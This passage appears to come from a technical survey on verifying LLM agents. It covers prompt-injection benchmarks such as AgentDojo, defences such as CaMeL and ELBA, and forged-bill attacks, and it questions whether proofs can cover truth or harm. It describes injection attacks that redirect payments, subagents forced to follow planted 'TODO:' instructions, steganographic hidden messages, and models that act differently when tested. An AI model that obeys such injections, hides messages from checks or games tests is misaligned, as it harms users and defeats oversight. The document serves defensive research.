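Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how much an opponent can reduce the reliability of prediction sets without changing the questions. They calibrated the sets for four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they added invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.

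An attacker can also do damage that someone who watches only average coverage might not notice. When the attack targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while average coverage across all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The attacker didn't need to know the right answers.

Some failures are easier to notice. Li calibrated network-traffic classifiers on one dataset and used them on another. The prediction sets never contained the right label, even where the model's first choice was right 78% of the time. But almost all the sets were empty, which would have warned an operator.

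A model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes the same problem as the invented messages, because something in the context changes the answer while the question stays the same. Such a model could pass all 299 tests and then misread real invoices, so the interval would be correct for the tests but not for the model's behaviour in use.

Claims A and B are yes-or-no guarantees for a whole program. They are counterexamples to Bensalem and colleagues' argument that the randomness of models makes such guarantees ill-defined, so probability bounds are the right goal. For claim D, though, a probability is the most anyone can offer, and one way of measuring it works even against opponents and against models that recognise tests.

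Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 payments in a month. Afterwards, the owner picks 300 of them at random and compares them with the invoices. If all 300 are right, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of that month's payments were wrong. This holds whoever wrote the invoices and however the model behaved, because the sample was drawn at random after the payments were made. But the result doesn't cover the next month, and nearly 100 wrong payments of up to 500 each could still have gone out.

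## Benchmark experiments with enforcement on and off

Researchers compare designs before anyone relies on them by running agents on shared sets of simulated tasks, with malicious instructions planted in the data. A random sample of last month's payments, by contrast, measures one assistant after it has acted. Researchers can also run the simulated tasks with the enforcement of labels or types off and on, which measures two things a noninterference theorem does not establish: how often attacks succeed when only the model's own judgement can stop them, and how much legitimate work the enforcement blocks.

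### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the benchmark that most of these experiments use. It simulates four settings in which an agent reads data and calls tools:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
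| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A *user task* is a request, for example to pay the bill in a certain file. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each security test pairs a user task with an injection task. The agent receives the user's request, and one of the files, messages or web pages it reads contains text telling it to carry out the attacker's goal. The original version of the benchmark has 629 pairs, and a later version has 949.

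*Utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Short programs compute both scores from the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. According to the Inspect Evals documentation page *AgentDojo*, the US AI safety institute later extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart.

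### Attacks that newer models resist

In 2025, Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o. For an ordinary agent with a single conversation, 152 injections succeeded without policy checks and none with them. The difference was clear because GPT-4o often followed the attacker's instructions.

Zhou and colleagues ran the Slack suite in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested CaMeL and their own Haskell system, ELBA, each with and without policies, and phrased the injections in three ways. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in every setting, even without policies, so this test couldn't show whether the policies helped.

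The models may still obey a text that nobody tried. By the formula from the previous section, 105 passes out of 105 would give an upper limit of 2.8% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. A real attacker looks for text that works. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they wanted others to add attacks aimed at each new defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attack sets often overstate protection, and that requests are most vulnerable when they let outside content determine the action.

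### Subagents forced to obey

To get a harder test, Zhou and colleagues stopped relying on the injected text to persuade the model. An ELBA agent reads outside data through subagents, which are further model calls whose prompts contain a task and the data. In the modified version, whenever the data contained "TODO:", the marker of one of the benchmark's injection formats, the program deleted the task and sent the subagent only the data, including the injection. They ran all 105 pairs seven times per model, or 735 runs for each condition:

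| Model | Injections resisted, policies off | Injections resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Without policies, between 114 and 310 attacks succeeded, although the same models had resisted every attack in the standard test. The policies stopped all of them. Their main rule is that when a model reads untrusted data, its permissions drop to those of the data's source.

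Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to supporting a claim about every response, because with the policies on, its result does not depend on the model recognising an attack. It is also much more likely than the standard test to expose a mistake in the set-up, such as a missing label check in one of the Slack tools, because its subagent follows the attacker's instructions. In the standard test no model tried to misuse a tool, so the missing check would probably have gone unnoticed.

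The test still covers only a small sample of responses. It fixes the subagent's prompt but not its answer, so a model can refuse the attacker's request or write a program that fails. This probably explains why many attacks did not succeed even without policies. A stricter test would skip the model and insert a program written by the attacker. Each run would still try only one program, while the soundness theorem for the host language covers every program.

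For Claude Opus 4.7 without policies, 57.8% of injections failed, with a 95% interval from 56.3% to 59.3%. Zhou and colleagues computed this interval from the seven repetitions, so it describes how much the figure would vary if someone ran the same 105 pairs again. It doesn't cover new tasks or attacks. They give no interval for the runs with policies because enforcement there is deterministic.

AgentDojo's own scoring program also counted 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks. In these runs, the attacker wanted the agent to open a fixed web address, and it did. The policies allow this if the request reveals no data. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 cases and found no violation, so 735 out of 735 means that no run broke the policy. An owner who objects to the visit itself needs a stricter policy.

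### What stopped the attacks in the banking suite

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on the banking suite. They ran the suite's 144 pairs three times with each of three models, and the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models, but some of those runs did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
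| LLMbda | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
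| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Two successes in 1,296 runs is weaker evidence for label checks than it sounds, because many of the attacks had little chance of working even without the checks. Both LLMbda's agent and CaMeL write their program before they read any outside data, so if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program contains no call to `send_money` that an attacker could misuse. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 pairs in this category, where the architecture generally stops the attack. Only the other 47 pairs test the enforcement, because in those the program already contains the calls that the attacker needs. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker tries to change the recipient.

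A model can undo the architecture's protection. One user task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With its policies off, CaMeL twice wrote a program with one branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker's text could then trigger any tool, and attacks from the supposedly harmless group succeeded. Agents such as ELBA and TACIT, which keep writing code after reading outside data, don't have this protection, so their type checks must handle every pair.

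The 47 harder pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. With GPT-5.2, the LLMbda agent resisted 139 of 141 attacks in this group, with a 95% interval from 90% to 99.8%. Even for 141 out of 141, the interval starts at 92.4%, because Garby and colleagues treat three runs of the same pair as one observation. The intervals for utility are wider because the suite has only 16 user tasks. With GPT-5.2, the LLMbda agent completed 75% of them, plus or minus 18.9 points, and CaMeL with policies on completed 37.5%, plus or minus 26.6 points. These intervals overlap, but a task-by-task comparison would be more precise.

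This comparison also cannot isolate the effect of sound label tracking, because Garby and colleagues never ran their own agent with enforcement off. Their agent also uses only some of CaMeL's policies and allows its planning model to endorse data. Without that permission, the agent completed six fewer tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5. Security did not measurably change, because no attack on these two models had succeeded with endorsement allowed either. Both successful attacks were on the agent running GPT-5.2, and the published results include no run of that model without endorsement. The claim that revoking endorsement would have stopped those attacks is therefore based on the label rules, which reject an untrusted payee.

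With policies on, none of the 588 scored AgentDojo runs contained a successful attack, although CaMeL's label tracking and retry loop can both leak secrets. Garby and colleagues found these leaks by studying the interpreter. AgentDojo's attacks don't exploit them, so its scores cannot show whether enforcement is sound or has gaps of this kind.

### The cost in completed tasks

The most consistent result in these experiments is the loss of utility. Each row below compares the same agent with its policy checks off and on, without an attack:

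| Agent and model | Suite | Completed, off | Completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano (Girrens and Wang) | All four | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Claude Opus 4.8 (Zhou and colleagues) | Slack | 76.2% | 28.6% |
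| ELBA, Claude Opus 4.8 (Zhou and colleagues) | Slack | 76.2% | 42.9% |

Across the four models Zhou and colleagues used, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. (Garby and colleagues quote 15 and 8 from an earlier version of the paper.) CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Under the forced attacks, policies reduced ELBA's completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points.

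Girrens and Wang traced where their system, SPA, loses tasks. About 81% of runs reached plan execution with flow control off, but only about 37% did with it on. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, usually because data from an outside source would have reached a tool that requires trusted input. Flow control also reduced the number of successful attacks from four to zero in 949 runs. That reduction is not worth the lost tasks to an owner who expects only attacks like these. Flow control looks better to an owner who expects a determined attacker, because the four successes are weak evidence of how often such an attacker could succeed.

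*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose less utility as models get better at planning and writing code. Zhou and colleagues' results only partly support this. Without policies or attacks, CaMeL completes about as many tasks as ELBA, so separating planning from reading loses few tasks in that setting. Most of the loss comes from the policies. A better model can't make a forbidden flow acceptable, but it can more often find a permitted way to complete the task. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

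A policy interferes little with useful work when it forbids only things the user never wants. Zhou and colleagues also gave 100 bibliography tasks to ELBA, with the type that accepts only DBLP entries, and to an ordinary agent with web search. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and ELBA in none of 925. The type check explains why ELBA's agent could not invent an entry, but it may not explain the whole difference in errors, because the two agents differ in other ways too.

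### TACIT's results

Odersky and colleagues first tested whether models perform worse when they have to write typed Scala programs instead of calling tools in the usual way. They used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. Neither benchmark includes attacks.

| Model | Airline, tool calls → TACIT | Shop, tool calls → TACIT | Software, tool calls → TACIT |
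|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | not tested |

The customer service figures are averages over ten runs per task. The drop on the software problems is five out of 300. Odersky and colleagues give no intervals, so the small differences may be noise, but there is no sign of a large drop in performance. These results are consistent with the losses on AgentDojo, because they show that models can write typed programs, while those losses come from policies that forbid something the task requires.

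To test security, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. They combined 12 ordinary requests with 10 injections to make 120 tests, and added 11 requests in which the user directly tried to extract the secrets. Without the protective type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in the injection tests, so those tests could not show a benefit for that model, but it leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 direct requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 3 of the 120 injection tests and 8 of the 11 direct requests. With the protective type, neither model leaked anything in the 131 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed more of the ordinary requests with protection (99.2%) than without it (83.3%). Odersky and colleagues suspect that their set-up caused this difference, because without protection the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user.

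Odersky and colleagues also ran all four AgentDojo suites with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. In 1,926 runs, one attack succeeded. They didn't repeat these runs without the type checks, so the results don't show how many attacks the models would have resisted by themselves. They describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's published figures, but the differences are large in some suites. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workspace tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

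TACIT's one failure is arguably a scoring error. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

### The forged bill

Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent were runs of the same pair, and they exploited a more serious problem. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The planning model endorsed the file's contents in advance, as the task required. The attacker had replaced those contents with their own payment request, and the agent paid the attacker.

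Garby and colleagues argue that four independent systems fail on the same kind of case, which they see as the limit of information-flow defences. Their evidence combines two different cases, the forged document and the quoted hotel review. The forged document also accounts for one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation. The hotel review accounts for the other, for the only successful attack on TACIT, and for one that Costa and colleagues discounted for FIDES. Only the forged document reveals a limit of flow control. The argument is right about that case, regardless of how many systems fail on it.

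Suppose the genuine bill asks for 98.70 to account A, and the forged one asks for the same amount to account B:

| | Genuine bill | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the contents | {U} | {U} |
| Result without endorsement | Payment blocked | Payment blocked |
| Result with endorsement | A receives 98.70 | B receives 98.70 |

The agent reads both files with the same tool, so both are labeled as untrusted data. A flow check decides based on the label, so it must treat them the same way. If it blocks both, the agent cannot complete the user's request, and three of the 16 banking tasks depend on a file in this way. If it allows both, the attacker can choose the payee.

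More precise tracking inside the program would not help, because the user's request itself conflicts with noninterference for trust. The untrusted file has to affect the payment, since a bill for 60 should lead to a payment of 60.

CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. The exclusion is defensible because the user let the file's contents determine the payment, and a human assistant with no other information would also pay the forged bill. But the owner still loses the money, so a program that pays bills needs information from a source other than the bill.

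The payment assistant's list of approved payees provides some protection, but a forged bill can still send too much to a supplier on the list. With digital signatures, the program can label the two files differently and endorse only bills signed with the biller's key. The protection then depends on the key and on the assumption that nobody can forge signatures. The program can also ask a person to approve an action. Zhou and colleagues point out that a sound check is useful here even if it blocks many legitimate actions, because people need to approve only the actions it blocks.

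Asking a model whether the file looks suspicious is weaker. It may catch clumsy forgeries, but someone also has to measure its reliability. Girrens and Wang note that such an attack doesn't need to contain any instruction to the agent. The forged bill may differ from the genuine one only in the account number, in which case nothing in its text shows that it is forged.

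## Truth, harm and the outside world: claims the program's semantics cannot state

A forged bill can differ from the genuine one only in the account number, so checking its text is not enough to show that it is genuine. Similarly, checking the text of the assistant's explanation to its user is not enough to establish claim E, that the explanation is true.

### The worst accepted response

Suppose a program passes on every response that its check accepts. Write Acc for the set of these responses and T for the set of texts with some desired property, such as truth. Then

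```
the user receives only texts in T, whatever the model returns    if and only if    Acc ⊆ T
```

If Acc contains even one text outside T, the model may return it, and the program will pass it on. A guarantee for every response is therefore limited by the worst response the check accepts, even if a well-trained model would almost never write it.

The payment assistant doesn't check the `reason` field, so the worst text it accepts might be "Your bank needs you to confirm this payment by phone", followed by an attacker's number. Claim E therefore can't be proved this way.

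A better check would accept only true texts, but truth depends on facts that the program may not have. Let d be the program's data, such as the email and the payment records. Many states of the world are compatible with d. The program can't tell them apart, so it accepts the same texts in all of them, and the condition becomes

```
Acc(d)  ⊆  T(w)    for every state of the world w that is compatible with d
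```

The check may therefore accept a text only if its truth follows from the data. It can accept "Paid 40 to the plumber" but not "The amount agrees with the quote", because the data are compatible with a state in which the plumber quoted 35. If the program also stores the quote, it can compare the two amounts and accept the second sentence if they match. Reliable records thus extend the provable part of claim E, but only to recorded facts.

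When the records don't answer a question, a program can report the evidence instead. In an example from Mitchell and Wang, a money-transfer program relies on a signature library whose documentation omits certain requirements. The analysis treats this omission as weak evidence that the library doesn't enforce those requirements.

A program can also satisfy claim E simply by putting "The model gave this reason:" before each response. The resulting sentence is true whatever the model returned, but the user still reads the attacker's phone number. An owner who wants protection from misleading text needs a stronger claim than E.

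### A fixed list of explanations

One fact has countless wordings, so it is hard to check free text against records. The programmer can instead let the model choose from a list:

```
1   "The email contains an invoice number."
2   "The amount is the same as in your last payment to this payee."
3   "The amount agrees with the stored quote."
4   no explanation
```

The program checks the first three sentences against its data and, if the model chooses a false one, uses option 4 instead. Claim E now holds for every response. The model can't insert a phone number, and a person can review every possible text before anyone uses the program.

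In exchange, the assistant can no longer explain anything the programmer didn't foresee, such as a surcharge for weekend work. Option 1 can also mislead, because it is true even of a forged invoice, and a user may take it as a sign that the invoice is genuine.

The guarantee comes from the program's tests, so a short list alone would not be enough. If the programmer adds "This is for last week's repair" to the list and the program has no record of repairs to check it against, the model can choose that sentence when it is false. The list then only makes it easy to find the worst response the program would accept.

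### Rice's theorem

Some arguments against verifying AI systems use a theorem that Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about partial computable functions, the functions that programs compute, including those that give no result for some inputs.

> **Rice's theorem.** Let P be a property that some partial computable functions have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes has P.

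*Proof.* Suppose the function that never gives a result lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program whose function has P. For any program Q and input x, build a new program:

```
R(y):   run Q on x and ignore the result;   then return G(y)
```

If Q finishes on x, R computes the same function as G and has P. If Q runs forever, R never gives a result and lacks P. An algorithm that decided P would therefore also decide whether Q finishes on x, and no algorithm can do that for all programs and inputs. ∎

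The theorem applies when a model writes an arbitrary program and a checker has to decide what the program computes. One can still prove something about a particular program, as the proofs of claims A and B do. Checkers that are sound but incomplete, such as type checkers, are also possible, so an engineer can accept only programs that are easy to verify. Some properties of how a program runs are decidable too. For example, one can find out whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

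A language model with a limited prompt length has finitely many inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the server's arithmetic is deterministic, one could in principle try them all, but there are too many to try in practice. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the Python testing library Hypothesis argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The speaker adds that a proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real model.

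Claim E fails for a different reason. The explanation is a text, and the owner can find out whether the plumber came last week by asking someone who was at home, but the program doesn't have that information.

### Harm without a definition

For other claims, nobody has agreed on what to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. One could define harm by the results of the advice, but this requires a very detailed model of the world, since the same advice can help one person and injure another. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Under either definition, people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

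Engineers often replace such a concept with a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies it. For the payment assistant, a proxy for honesty might be whether an explanation cites an invoice number and a date. But if developers train a model to pass this check, it may learn to add a number and a date to any text, and the check would then no longer indicate honesty. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Systems that are better at optimising need more accurate specifications.

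One can prove general facts about acceptable results without defining "acceptable". Let φ(prompt, context, result) be true if the result is acceptable, and count an attack as successful if it makes φ false. Suppose φ requires a result to be both useful and harmless. A model writes code for the task, and a second component runs the code only if it can prove that the code is harmless. If the code is useful with probability at least 0.95, and the second component reaches the right verdict with probability at least 0.98, then by the union bound both happen with probability at least 0.93.

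In this design, the creative model has to write code with enough structure and annotation for the second component to find a proof. Otherwise the second component rejects even harmless code.

The design works well for "the code deletes nothing outside this folder", because a programmer can write that condition down. It works less well for "the email that the code sends does not mislead its reader". Nobody has a formula for that φ, so the second component would have to be another language model, which might be wrong too.

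### Readers who act on what they read

Even a precise claim can concern events that the trace doesn't record. Suppose the owner wants a guarantee that the assistant's messages never lead the user to add a fraudulent payee to the approved list. The trace contains the messages but ends before the user reacts.

The semantics can include the user as another oracle. If the user can do anything after any message, they can add a fraudulent payee even when the assistant sends only "No payment made", so the guarantee fails for every assistant. If the user adds a payee only after the bank has confirmed who owns the account, and the bank makes no mistakes, the guarantee holds for every message, however manipulative.

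Neither version distinguishes an honest assistant from a manipulative one. To do that, the semantics would have to describe how different messages change what the user does, which requires evidence about people. The second version is still useful, because the owner can enforce it by making the bank's confirmation a technical requirement.

The effect of a text can also depend on who reads it. An ordinary-looking message might contain a hidden instruction that only an accomplice with a secret key can recover. If the hiding method is secure, no check with realistic computing power can tell this message from a harmless one, even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm.

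### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the outside world into the proof. Their *guaranteed safe AI* has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or computes an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

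They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, and its assumptions are hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models that experts have audited and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Claim A comes close to this level because it holds for every email and every response, but it assumes that the bank carries out the order it receives.

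Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The two versions of the user described above are models of this kind, and they show why it is hard to choose the size of the set. A large set makes many useful claims false, but a small one may leave out what real users do.

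### Whether a world model solves the problem or moves it

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather list the possible threats and examine each one directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world may be too complex to model, and gave three replies. The first is that the proof can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37. If ε is only an average over all runs, the guarantee is again the union bound, 1 − nε, which is zero here. Someone also has to find ε, and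 past measurements may not be enough when the AI system itself is changing the world.

Their second reply is that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might follow. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody understands, whereas people have to be able to audit the verifier's model.

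The third reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is their best argument. A list of threats also rests on assumptions, and it is harder to tell whether the list is complete. The argument supports using world models to organise assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

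Much of the dispute depends on how ambitious the specification is. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. The speaker replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. But they list a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens among the easier tasks. This resembles claim A, because the machine compares each order with a list. The proof needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

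Proponents also suggest verifying something simpler than a network with billions of parameters. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. It shows that a proof doesn't always have to deal with the network itself, but it doesn't help with harm, which, unlike addition, has no exact definition.

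The same speaker wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring measured bounds more than it supports requiring proofs, because drug regulators rely on trials in people.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also rejects building verified tools instead of general AI. It argues that machine learning will outperform hand-written software at many tasks, and that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action. This is a good argument against relying on tools alone, but it doesn't affect verified code around a model, because claim A stays true when the payment assistant runs in a loop. The speaker favours such uses of formal verification and wants it to be one method among several.

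### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple later led an attempt to build such systems at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA (2025), the Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million to combine scientific world models with proofs. It aimed to develop "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The plan changed within the year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon provide many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team for that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

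*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, moves £18 million from training models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools improve.

Dalrymple and Ammann attribute this change mainly to the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that world models have failed. But it moves the work to an area where engineers can write precise specifications and proofs have already helped. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The new plan suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness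 in scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or the climate.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected by a system can decide which risks are acceptable. Another planned tool would compare observations with the world model while the system runs. If the payment assistant's proof assumes that users add only confirmed payees, this tool could stop all payments as soon as an unconfirmed payee appears on the list.

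Someone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it applies to the system they are using. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise evaluates formal verification partly by how well the verified model matches the implemented system. Customers of a hosted language model can't check this themselves.
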